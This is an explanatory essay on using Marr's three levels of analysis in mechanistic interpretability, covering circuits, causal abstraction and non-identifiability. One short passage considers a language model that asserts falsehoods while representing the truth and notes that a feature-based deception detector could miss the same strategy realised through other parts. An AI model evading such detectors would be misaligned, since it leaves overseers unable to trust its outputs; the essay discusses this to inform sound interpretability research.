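# Applying Marr's levels to mechanistic interpretability of neural networks

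## Marr's three levels and the argument for naming one

Marr's levels of analysis are three kinds of question about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what representations and steps it uses, and which physical parts carry out those steps. The neuroscientist David Marr developed them in *Vision* (1982) to study sight, and cognitive scientists have since applied them to many other subjects. Since about 2020, several researchers have proposed applying them to artificial neural networks, especially in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. These researchers ask anyone who claims to have explained something about a network to say which of the three questions the explanation answers.

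A neural network consists of simple units joined by links. Each link has a weight, a number that training adjusts, and each unit has an activation, a value that depends on the weighted sum of the activations feeding into it. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change with the input. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Transformers contain attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations rather than in a single unit.

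A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers think produces a given behaviour. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example. When a model reads that John and Mary went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, it predicts "Mary" using components that detect the repeated name, components that inhibit it, and heads that copy. To find circuits, researchers often use interchange interventions, also called activation patching. They store some of the network's activations on one input, substitute them for the corresponding activations on a second input, and check whether the output changes.

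### The cash register

Marr explained the levels with a supermarket cash register. The register performs addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, taking (3, 4) to 7. Marr explained why it should add rather than multiply by pointing to what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price.

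These four conditions are not quite enough to define addition, although Marr thought they were. A shop that charged the cube root of the sum of the cubed prices would satisfy all four, but it would sell two one-dollar items for $1.26. Ruling that out requires a further constraint, for instance that two identical items cost twice as much as one. Adding a constraint doesn't change the form of Marr's explanation. The computational level still covers both the function and why the function suits its task or environment.

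The register could add in more than one way. At the algorithmic level, an investigator asks which representations it uses for numbers and which steps it applies to them. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each notation makes some facts easy to read off and others hard. A decimal machine can add the rightmost digits first and carry whenever a column passes 9. At the implementational level, the investigator asks which parts realise those digits and carries, such as the gears in an old till or the transistors in a newer one. A child adding with pencil and paper may be following the same algorithm as either machine.

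Marr kept the levels apart because different facts call for explanations at different levels. The afterimage a person sees after staring at a light bulb comes mainly from the physical mechanisms of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. A neural network in the brain with two stable states may well be part of the cause, but an explanation that mentioned only the network would omit the fact that the drawing has two plausible three-dimensional interpretations.

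Marr's levels can be confused with levels of size, which Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, call "levels of organisation". A whole is at a higher level of organisation than its parts, so the units, heads, layers and full model of a transformer form such a scale. Marr's levels apply at every point on this scale. For a single attention head, one can ask what function it computes and why that function is useful to the rest of the network, what steps it uses to compute it, and which weights implement those steps. So a finding about one neuron is not implementational merely because a neuron is small.

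Bechtel and Shagrir also complain that most commentators on Marr keep the "what" of the computational level and drop the "why". Their example is a brainstem network that turns eye-velocity signals into eye-position signals. The function it computes is mathematical integration, and the reason it computes this function lies outside the network, in the eyes. The distance an eye has moved is the integral of its velocity, so a network that multiplied or factorised its inputs would point the eyes at the wrong place.

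### From vision to language models

In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio (1976) originally distinguished four levels, which they called "nearly independent": the nature of a computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the hardware. By 1982 Marr had three. He was arguing against neuroscientists who hoped to explain perception from the activity of single cells. "You cannot understand stereopsis simply by thinking about neurons," Marr wrote. Stereopsis is the ability to see depth with two eyes.

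In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) applied Marr's levels to machine learning because they thought the field's debates kept repeating without being resolved. One example is the objection that DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from reward, does not really know what a paddle or a ball is. At the computational level, the objection is that DQN's goal of maximising the score does not refer to objects, and the remedy is a different goal. At the implementational level, the objection is that a convolutional network's representations suit discrete objects badly, and the remedy is a different network. A defender who answers one version has not answered the other, and each side thinks its opponent missed the point. Hamrick and Mohamed therefore want people to refer to the levels explicitly when they argue. They expect and welcome disagreement with some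 of their own classifications because it makes assumptions explicit.

Their algorithmic level for DQN is its learning rule, so they analyze how the system learns, not what the trained network does. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) takes up the trained network. Unless we interpret the network's internals, Marr's levels apply to it only trivially: the vectors are the representations and the forward pass is the algorithm. An informative algorithmic-level claim has to identify what the vectors represent and what procedure the arithmetic carries out. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) propose their own multilevel framework for doing this. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) match methods from cognitive science to each of Marr's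 three levels.

An explanation at the computational level can make a risky prediction without requiring a look inside the network. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the task language models are trained on, predicting the next word of Internet text. A system shaped by that task should lean towards probable text whenever it is unsure of the answer, even where probability ought to be irrelevant. For example, a model unsure whether a list has 29 or 30 letters should lean towards "30", because people write that number far more often.

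McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the items in lists of 1 to 100 items, with thirty lists of each length. Ku and colleagues cite the starkest contrast: GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. Across all lengths, GPT-4's accuracy at counting letters had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how often a number occurs in web text, compared with 0.76 for the number's size. Small numbers are both more common and easier to count to, so McCoy and colleagues also compared common numbers with their rarer neighbours, which holds size constant on average. GPT-4 was again much more accurate on the common numbers.

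These figures are dated, since they come from a mid-2023 version of GPT-4. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency in OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 on a cipher task, where accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. They did not test whether output probability affects o1's counting.

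The explanation of the counting result includes a function, a reason and a confirmed prediction, but no algorithm. GPT-4 might have kept a running tally and shifted towards a familiar number at the end, or it might have estimated the length and rounded. Either algorithm would favour 30 over 29.

### The argument and its premises

Suppose a language model continues "the keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". One researcher says the model matches verbs to subjects because doing so helps it predict text. Another says it stores whether the subject is singular or plural when it reads the subject, then retrieves that information at the verb. A third says a direction in the activations of a middle layer encodes "plural" and two attention heads carry that information forward. All three explanations could be right. An interchange intervention that swaps the value along that direction and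 changes "are" to "is" gives good evidence for the claim about the direction. By itself, it does not show when the model computes the subject's number or what steps it follows to use it, and it has no bearing on why the model tracks number.

The difference between levels matters more for deception. A developer may want to know whether training rewards a model for misleading people, what steps lead the model to assert a falsehood while it represents the truth, or which features and heads are active when it does. A detector built on those features relies only on the answer to the third question, so it would miss the same strategy if the model carried it out through other parts.

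The general argument for naming the level has three premises:

1. Several algorithms can compute the same function, and several arrangements of parts can realise the same algorithm. Evidence at one level therefore does not settle a claim at another.
2. Interpretability papers often give evidence at one level and word the conclusion at another.
3. A researcher who names the level of a claim exposes that gap and shows what further evidence would fill it.

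Critics can accept that functions and algorithms have many realisations and still object to "does not settle", because the levels constrain one another. Marr thought that the brain's many connections favour parallel algorithms, while a conventional computer's sparse wiring favours serial ones. Vilas and colleagues build their method on such constraints. They point out that neuroscientists had long known where the brain's speech circuits are, but understood what each structure does only after someone had proposed a sequence of computational steps to look for.

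The reply is that levels can constrain one another and still answer different questions. A till with ten-toothed wheels probably does not use binary arithmetic, but the wheels do not explain why a shop adds prices. This reply is right as far as it goes, but it weakens the premise that evidence at one level does not settle claims at another. In a small enough system, facts about the parts might rule out every algorithm except one. The premise is best read as a default that a researcher can overturn with an argument. Causal abstraction, which compares interventions on a network with interventions on a candidate algorithm, is the main attempt to supply such an argument.

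The claim that papers word their conclusions at the wrong level rests on examples, not a count. Vilas and colleagues write that a great many studies use patching to find a neuron or circuit that affects a behaviour, then treat this as explaining the mechanism without saying what operation that part performs. Their cautionary example is factual recall. Researchers had traced facts in a GPT model to certain middle layers. Later work found that this tracing was not a reliable guide to where editing the facts succeeds, though one would naturally expect it to be. Vilas and colleagues suspect, but do not claim to have shown, that people had assigned those layers the wrong operation because nobody had spelled out step by step how the model produces its answer.

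Love (2015) observes in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* that a scientist's preferred level determines even what counts as evidence. If so, readers need to know the level to judge whether the evidence is of the right kind. Naming the level allows that judgment but doesn't supply any missing evidence.

Another objection comes from researchers who take all this as an instruction to start at the top level, with a theory of what the network computes. Cognitive scientists who favour that order often give the example of a pocket calculator with unfamiliar symbols, whose algorithm is much easier to work out for someone who already knows that it adds. Bechtel and Shagrir ask how anyone would find out that it adds. Marr looked for cues in the environment, but they think he overestimated how often those cues are obvious.

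Bottom-up researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to study networks "without a priori theories", in Chris Olah's words, by taking a network apart into small pieces, finding out what each does and building up from there. They reasonably worry that someone who searches a network for a concept chosen in advance may well find it, even if the network works in some other way.

Vilas and colleagues answer that bottom-up research also depends on theory, because the researcher chooses which component to study, which behaviour to measure and which inputs to vary. For years, many researchers looked for meaning in single neurons, assuming that the neuron was the right unit to study. Evidence then accumulated that networks often store features as directions spread over many neurons. This argument does not show that top-down work goes better, and Vilas and colleagues concede that top-down findings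 have misled people when nobody tested the assumptions behind them.

Pillow (2024), a neuroscientist who taught the three levels for years before turning against them, goes further and finds them inapplicable to many forms of inquiry. Pillow also counts it against Marr that his own programme for understanding vision failed while deep learning rose. That failure is a reason to distrust Marr's advice about where to start. It is a weaker objection to asking researchers to state the level of a finished claim, which those who work bottom-up can do as easily as anyone. If Pillow is right that some good findings fit no level, researchers should be able to answer "none of these".

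### Symbols and surprisal

For decades, some cognitive scientists have argued that human thought must run on symbols because of what people can do. People combine familiar elements in new ways, produce sentences that nobody has produced before and learn from a handful of examples. Symbolic systems such as grammars and logic do the same by construction, while older neural networks did it badly. This contrast no longer holds for modern networks. For example, Griffiths and colleagues cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shares.

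Griffiths and colleagues say that whether the behaviour of neural networks refutes symbolic theories of mind depends on the level. The old evidence no longer supports symbols at the algorithmic level, because systems built without symbolic rules now behave in much the same way. Symbols are still useful at the computational level, where languages, logic and computer code describe the problems that people and networks have to solve. The networks also acquired these abilities by training on data that such symbolic systems generated. Separating the levels also makes clear what evidence is still missing. A network might implement a symbolic system internally, and only interpretability research, not more tests of behaviour, can show whether it does.

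The second dispute concerns reading. The surprisal of a word $w$ in a context $c$ is $-\log p(w \mid c)$, so an unexpected word has high surprisal. According to Surprisal Theory, such a word also takes more effort to read. Psycholinguists now usually obtain the probabilities from a language model. Many regard Surprisal Theory as a computational-level theory because the formula contains only the word and its context and does not specify how the reader processes them.

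Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, deny this. They compared three models of similar size: GPT-2 and Pythia, which predict the next word, and RoBERTa, which fills in blanks. On 3,085 sentences for which people had supplied endings, the final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92. The researchers then applied each model's output step to its earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and checked how many of the top ten guesses were real words. In GPT-2, the share was fairly high in almost every layer. In Pythia, it started very low, rose, and levelled off around layer 10 of 13. In RoBERTa, it started high, fell in the middle layers and rose again.

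A computational-level theory is supposed to hold whatever the algorithm, so different routes to similar probabilities are no objection to it, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues accept that such theories allow many realisations. Their better point is that a number from an opaque model comes without an explanation of which function readers compute or why that function suits reading. The number is not an algorithmic-level theory either, since most researchers who use it do not vary the algorithm to see whether it matters.

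Buxó-Lugo and colleagues call the models "algorithmically distinct", but their evidence is a set of readouts from each layer. GPT-2 and RoBERTa each use one matrix both to encode words at the start and to score them at the end, whereas Pythia uses two separate matrices. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues attribute the absence of words in Pythia's early-layer readouts to that difference. Two networks could go through the same steps but store the intermediate results along different directions, and their logit lens readouts could then look quite different. The readouts therefore show that the models arrange their activations differently, but showing that they also run different algorithms would require evidence about what the layers compute.

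## What counts as a mechanistic explanation, and where circuits belong

Philosophers of science call a set of parts a mechanism when their organised activity produces some phenomenon. A mechanistic explanation describes what the parts are, what each one does, and how they are organised in space and time. For the circulation of the blood, the parts include the heart's chambers and valves, their activities include contracting and opening, and their organisation includes the order in which the chambers contract. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) applies a similar definition to neural networks, in which a mechanism performs its function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation.

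In *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, Zednik interprets Marr's levels as questions about what a mechanism does and why, which operations it uses, and which parts carry them out. Explaining a behaviour fully requires answering all of these questions.

### Sketches and their gaps

A mechanistic explanation with gaps is called a mechanism sketch. Identifying a causally relevant part without explaining what it does, a practice Vilas and colleagues criticise, yields only a sketch. Filler terms such as "encode", "produce" and "represent" can hide the gap because they suggest an activity without describing it. For example, "Layer 17 encodes the capital of France" leaves open whether the layer looks up the capital, receives it from an earlier layer or narrows down a list of candidates.

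This kind of gap may explain why tracing a fact to certain layers did not reliably show where to edit it. Swapping activations tests whether information about the fact passes through a layer, whereas editing changes the layer's weights. A layer could carry the fact without being the only one able to supply it, so rewriting its weights might achieve little. A complete description of the mechanism would not guarantee a successful edit, but it would specify which operation the edit is meant to change.

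Sketches are still useful, and Vilas and colleagues encourage researchers to test and build on them, provided that someone intends to fill them in. Zednik discusses a minimum standard from the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver. The variables in a model must correspond to features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables to causal relations between its components. An incomplete model can meet this standard if what it includes is correct.

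Cognitive scientists' models of memory or attention usually list operations but leave out which parts of the brain perform them. Bechtel and Shagrir note that some philosophers regard all computational and algorithmic accounts as sketches for this reason. Zednik would complete such a model by localising each operation in a part. Interpretability researchers can intervene on any unit, so they often have the parts first and must look for the operations.

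### Recalling a capital city

As an example of a fuller explanation, Vilas and colleagues propose one for factual recall. They use four levels, including a version of the level Marr had dropped by 1982.

At the computational level, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). The model receives an incomplete triple, (France, capital, ?), and has to return a completion that belongs to a fixed set of facts. One correct answer doesn't show that a model has this capacity, since the model might say "Paris" merely because the word often appears near "France". Asking for France's largest port would distinguish the two cases. One reason for a model to have this capacity is that knowing facts helps it predict text. Vilas and colleagues point to settings such as chatbots, where users expect the truth, but that can't be the whole reason, since language models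 recall facts before anyone turns them into chatbots.

Their candidate algorithm scores every attribute in a vocabulary. One step boosts the attributes associated with the subject, another boosts those associated with the relation, and a third boosts those associated with the two together. The algorithm then combines the scores and returns the attribute with the highest total. If combining means adding, the scores might look like this, with invented numbers:

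| Attribute | Boost from "France" | Boost from "capital" | Boost from both together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Lyon | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

"France" favours French cities and "capital" favours capitals, so Paris wins even without the joint boost.

The next level down contains primitives, the basic operations from which the network builds its algorithms. Vilas and colleagues suggest a key-value memory as the primitive for boosting. Each key is a vector that detects a pattern in the input, and its paired value is a vector that supplies associated information.

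At the implementational level, the MLP layers of a transformer are good candidates for realising this memory. These layers process each position in the text separately. Leaving out some constants, an MLP layer with input $x$ computes

$$\sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

where the keys $k_i$ come from the layer's first weight matrix, the values $v_i$ come from its second, and $f$ lets strong matches through while suppressing negative ones. A key that matches "France" therefore adds a value that can raise the scores of "Paris" and "Lyon". Attention layers can also realise key-value memories.

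The proposal predicts that some keys in the middle layers respond strongly to the subject's name, and that their values promote that subject's attributes. It would count against the proposal if the values promoted unrelated words, or if an untrained network showed the same pattern. Vilas and colleagues assembled the proposal from other researchers' findings as a worked example, and they do not claim to have demonstrated the whole mechanism.

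Some of their boundaries between levels are sharper than others. They concede that algorithms and primitives share a vocabulary, so deciding whether key-value lookup is a primitive or just another step requires evidence about whether networks reuse it as a building block. They think the implementational level is easy to recognise because it uses the designers' terms, such as "MLP layer" and "attention head", but they also allow researchers to divide a network into parts that its designers never specified, including directions in its activations. The vocabulary of a claim therefore doesn't reliably show its level.

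### Matching the steps as well as the answers

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic interpretability. It must be model-level, meaning it explains the network itself and not the product built around it, which includes prompts, tools and a rule for choosing words from the network's probabilities. It must be ontic, meaning it refers to things that exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" describes a cause but fails this condition because the aether does not exist. It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning it goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. It must also be falsifiable, so that evidence could count against it. Vilas and colleagues suggest a demanding check for this, which is to ask how likely the method would be to reveal the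 proposed mechanism's absence if it were absent.

The causal-mechanistic condition rules out explanations by correlation (shark attacks rise with ice cream sales), by general law ("the rod expanded because metals expand when heated"), and by purpose ("the heart exists to pump blood").

At the computational level, researchers explain why a network computes a certain function by pointing to its task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude purposes, so they would not count that reason alone as a mechanistic explanation. Zednik does include such reasons, partly because knowing a mechanism's surroundings helps researchers work out what the mechanism does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could accept that argument, since it is mainly about how to find mechanisms.

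The ban on gaps is harder to apply. Taken literally, it excludes every mechanism sketch, including many studies called mechanistic interpretability. It works better as a goal, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves measure success in degrees.

That measure depends on distinguishing two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's as well. Suppose a machine doubles a number twice to multiply it by four. Given 6, it stores 12 and then 24. Someone who thinks it uses repeated addition would expect 6, 12, 18 and 24. This explanation is behaviourally faithful because it gives the right output for every whole number, but it isn't explanatorily faithful because the machine doesn't store 18 when given 6.

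An explanation is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the model's actual activations. To apply this definition, a researcher needs a rule for translating between the quantities an algorithm tracks and activations, because a running total is one number while a layer may have thousands of activations. The algorithm's steps also need not line up with layers, since a network could spread one step over three layers or complete two steps in one layer.

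Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions, it is probably close to the truth, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. This argument is weaker if a rival explanation could pass the same tests, a problem known as non-identifiability.

### One circuit on several levels

The induction circuit continues repeated sequences, so after A B … A it predicts B. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* uses the example "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and "Dursley" becomes "Durs" and "ley". Since "ley" followed "Durs" the first time, the circuit predicts "ley" again.

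In the standard account, the circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head marks each position with the token just before it. At the second "Durs", the later head finds the position marked "Durs", which holds "ley", and copies "ley" into the prediction. Texts often repeat names and phrases, so this procedure helps a model predict what comes next.

This account includes a function, a reason, a sequence of steps and a set of parts, but authors who use Marr's levels disagree about where circuits like this belong. Ku and colleagues list circuits under implementation and give induction heads as an example. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) put circuit studies there too. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* calls circuit research "algorithmic interpretation" and research on what networks represent "semantic interpretation", and places both on Marr's algorithmic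 level. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) also put circuit analysis on that level in their overview, *Understanding Large Language Models*.

| Source | Place of the induction circuit | What counts as implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Ku and colleagues | Implementational | Neurons, circuits and patterns of activity |
| He and colleagues | Implementational | The parts that realise an algorithm |
| Vilas and colleagues | Primitive operation | The network parts that realise the primitives |
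| *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* | Algorithmic | The physical or software medium |
| Keller and Eisenmann | Algorithmic | Individual neurons |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Algorithmic | Matrix arithmetic and the hardware that runs it |
| Hamrick and Mohamed | None, since the levels describe the learning process | Architecture and other choices made in building the learner |

Ku et al. and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* classify induction heads or the induction circuit by name. Vilas et al. cite the main paper on induction heads as work on primitives. The other placements follow from what each source says about circuits or levels in general.

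Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use different criteria to assign findings to levels. Ku and colleagues sort largely by method. Their algorithmic level covers what researchers can infer from behaviour, such as patterns of error and judgments of similarity, and their implementational level covers what researchers learn by looking inside. A patching experiment that established the order of marking, matching and copying would therefore count as implementational, although the order of steps is what Marr meant by an algorithm.

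Keller and Eisenmann sort explanations by the kind of unit involved, and they call this sorting rough. One of their neuron-level explanations, "this neuron activates for military related words", is a claim about what the network represents, so it belongs on Marr's algorithmic level. Their main circuit example fits its label better. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and traced features that led from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. This finding includes both representations and an order of steps.

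In the case of factual recall, it may matter little whether a finding is labeled as algorithm or implementation. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues found that a model adds up several separate contributions to reach the right attribute. Vilas and colleagues draw on this research for the candidate algorithm they propose. Ku and colleagues discuss the same research under implementation, yet they describe what it found as an algorithm. The two groups do not seem to disagree about what the model does.

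### Realiser or step

An attention head can belong to either the implementation level or the algorithmic level, depending on the question. If we ask what carries out the step "mark each token with its predecessor", the answer is the earlier head, so the head is part of the implementation. If we ask what program the chips are running, the head's operation is one of the program's steps. Similarly, in ordinary software, an instruction that adds two numbers helps implement a spreadsheet's total, and is also a task that logic gates carry out in several steps.

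The word "circuit" adds to the confusion. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a circuit as a subgraph $C = (V_C, E_C)$ of the network that contains a coherent computational process, where $V_C$ is a set of the network's neurons and $E_C$ is a set of its weighted connections. Someone who thinks of the subgraph, which is a collection of parts, will call a circuit implementational, while someone who thinks of the process, which is a series of steps, will call it algorithmic.

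So the disagreement is mostly about terminology. Hamrick and Mohamed are a separate case because they ask how a system learns, and circuits are a product of learning.

Verbal disagreements can still mislead people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that we know "essentially all there is to know formally" about the implementational level. This is true of matrix arithmetic, although a complete record of the arithmetic for one input proves what the network outputs but explains little about how it solves the task. For He and colleagues, the implementational level includes questions such as whether a model represents an intention to deceive in a few parts or throughout the network. Anyone who applied their definition to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sentence would wrongly conclude that researchers had already answered those questions.

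A deeper objection is that neural networks have no clear boundary between algorithm and implementation for the labels to mark. Ku and colleagues themselves say that networks blur this line. An ordinary computer can run many programs on one processor, so an engineer can describe the program and the processor separately. In a trained network, the same weights make up the parts and determine the procedure, so changing them changes both.

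*Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a blog post on the philosophy of mind, makes a broader case against neatly separating algorithms from hardware. Not every algorithm runs on every machine, so finding out which steps a system takes also requires learning about its components. The post also argues that there are many mechanistic levels, not just one for algorithms and one for hardware. For example, a computer's processor contains arithmetic units and memory registers, which contain logic circuits, which contain logic gates.

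However, the post grants that at any of these levels of a computer, we can ask what the system computes, what algorithm it uses, and how that algorithm is implemented. Having many mechanistic levels gives researchers more places to ask Marr's three questions, but the questions remain distinct. Even when researchers need to study the parts to discover the steps, asking about the parts is different from asking about the steps. Zednik expects research on operations and research on parts to become increasingly intertwined, but still distinguishes the two.

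Zednik also has a reason for drawing the line between operations and parts rather than between abstract and concrete descriptions. If an algorithm were only an abstract description of what the hardware does, a full description of the hardware would seem to explain everything, and the algorithm would be redundant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's scheme faces this problem, since matrix arithmetic already determines every output. They answer that a good explanation compresses the arithmetic into something a person can understand. That is a good reason to look for algorithms, but it makes an algorithm's value depend partly on its readers' needs.

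A researcher can avoid the dispute over whether an attention head counts as implementation by writing out the claim about the induction circuit in full. The model predicts B after A B … A. It marks each token with its predecessor, finds the earlier token whose mark matches the current token, and copies that earlier token. An earlier and a later attention head carry out these steps. A reader can check each of these statements without settling the dispute.

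Other behaviours may be harder to describe this way. One head may do several jobs, or a network may spread a single step over many heads. The relevant parts may then be directions in the activations rather than whole components. Some computations may not divide into steps that a person could follow. A researcher who finds the parts but not the steps can still report the function and the parts, and say that the steps are unknown.

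## When a circuit shows which algorithm a network runs

Causal abstraction tests whether a network runs a particular algorithm. The researcher changes something inside the network and makes the corresponding change in the algorithm. The network passes if its resulting values, translated into the algorithm's variables, match the values the algorithm produces.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this condition as

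$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the low-level system (the network) and $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level system (the algorithm). $i$ is an intervention on the network, such as fixing two of its activations, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under that intervention. $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all of a system's variables when it runs. The alignment map $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The equation must hold for every intervention that $\omega$ can translate.

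### A network that compares two pairs

Psychologists sometimes show an animal or a child two pairs of objects and ask whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Two circles and two squares get a "yes" because both pairs match. A circle with a star and a square with a moon also get a "yes" because neither pair matches. Two circles and a square with a moon get a "no" because only the circles match. People and chimpanzees can do this task, pigeons have not shown that they can, and some psychologists have argued that it requires symbols. The obvious symbolic algorithm compares the objects within the first pair, does the same for the second pair, and then compares the two results.

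Geiger and colleagues built a small network that implements this algorithm. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit replaces a negative sum with 0. The first two units in the first hidden layer compute $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$, so at most one of them is active, and only when the first two inputs differ. The other two units do the same for the last two inputs.

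Let $a$ be the sum of the first two activations and $b$ the sum of the other two. The second hidden layer computes $a-b$, $b-a$, $a$ and $b$, again with negative values set to 0. The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

$$y = \max(0,\ |a-b| - 0.99(a+b))$$

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". The alignment map assigns "same" to the first verdict if the first two activations are equal, and it treats the second verdict likewise.

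On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer should be "no". If we replace the first pair's activations with those from an input that starts (0, 1), the first verdict in the algorithm changes to "different". Both verdicts are then "different", so the answer should become "yes".

| | Original run | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
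| Second hidden layer | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Output | 0.01 | 0 |
| Answer | no | yes |

By itself, this swap shows only that the two activations affect the answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish this causal relevance from a causal role, the job a component does. They recommend establishing a role by stating the operation in advance and predicting what an intervention will and won't change. If the network runs the algorithm, activations from an input that starts (1, 0) should also turn "no" into "yes", and activations from one that starts (0, 0) should make no difference. Both predictions are correct.

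The test covers only activations that some input can produce. No input activates both of the first two units, because $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ can't both be positive. If a researcher forced both units to 1, the alignment map would map them to "equal" and the algorithm would output "no", but the network would output "yes". Geiger and colleagues' alignment maps exclude such cases. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends partly on which interventions the test includes.

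Trained networks rarely keep each variable in a separate group of units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned a version of the task, in which earlier research had found no separate group for each verdict. Researchers could find the verdicts only after rotating a layer's activations, that is, describing them along new axes. An alignment map for a trained network therefore usually re-describes the activations, then reads each variable from its own part of the new description.

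### Thousands of explanations for XOR

The hand-built network contains more than one circuit that does the whole task. For inputs of 0 and 1, deleting the last two units of the second layer wouldn't change any answer, because $|a-b|$ is already 0 when the pairs are alike and 1 when they aren't.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another could check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The two algorithms always give the same output but compute different intermediate values. If both pass the same test for which algorithm the network runs, the test can't distinguish between them, a problem called non-identifiability.

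Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits by running the subgraphs of the network as separate networks, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit. A unit can have more than one reading because the reading depends on which activations count as "on". For example, suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The rest of the circuit seems to rule out only a few of these readings.

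They also searched in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for units that could hold each one's intermediate values. They kept a mapping only if every interchange intervention had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm. This is the more troubling result for causal abstraction, because two different algorithms passed its test in the same network.

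With other seeds and other simple logic gates, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Of the networks with at least one explanation, none had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had only one mapping.

The totals overstate how much some of these explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, and they count a circuit with a dispensable connection separately from the same circuit without it. A function with four possible inputs also provides few cases for testing an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several gates at once, the counts fell as gates were added, up to about four, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. A language model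 has far more tasks than these networks but also far more units, so it is hard to guess whether it would have more or fewer valid explanations. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, though the researchers did not work out how many algorithms those represented.

### When the alignment map does the computing

Méloux and colleagues looked for variables in groups of individual units. More flexible alignment maps make the problem worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if there is no limit on the map, every algorithm that computes the right function passes the test on a network that meets five conditions:

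1. The possible inputs form a list, perhaps an endless one, as texts and digital images do.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The network passes the test only because the proof builds the algorithm's answers into the map. Each layer keeps inputs distinct, so its activations identify the input. A single real number can encode which input it was, so the map can re-describe the layer with coordinates that each identify the input. Swapping one coordinate then creates a combination that doesn't occur when the network runs normally. Nothing constrains how the map translates this combination back into activations, so it can be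 defined to give activations that produce the output the algorithm requires.

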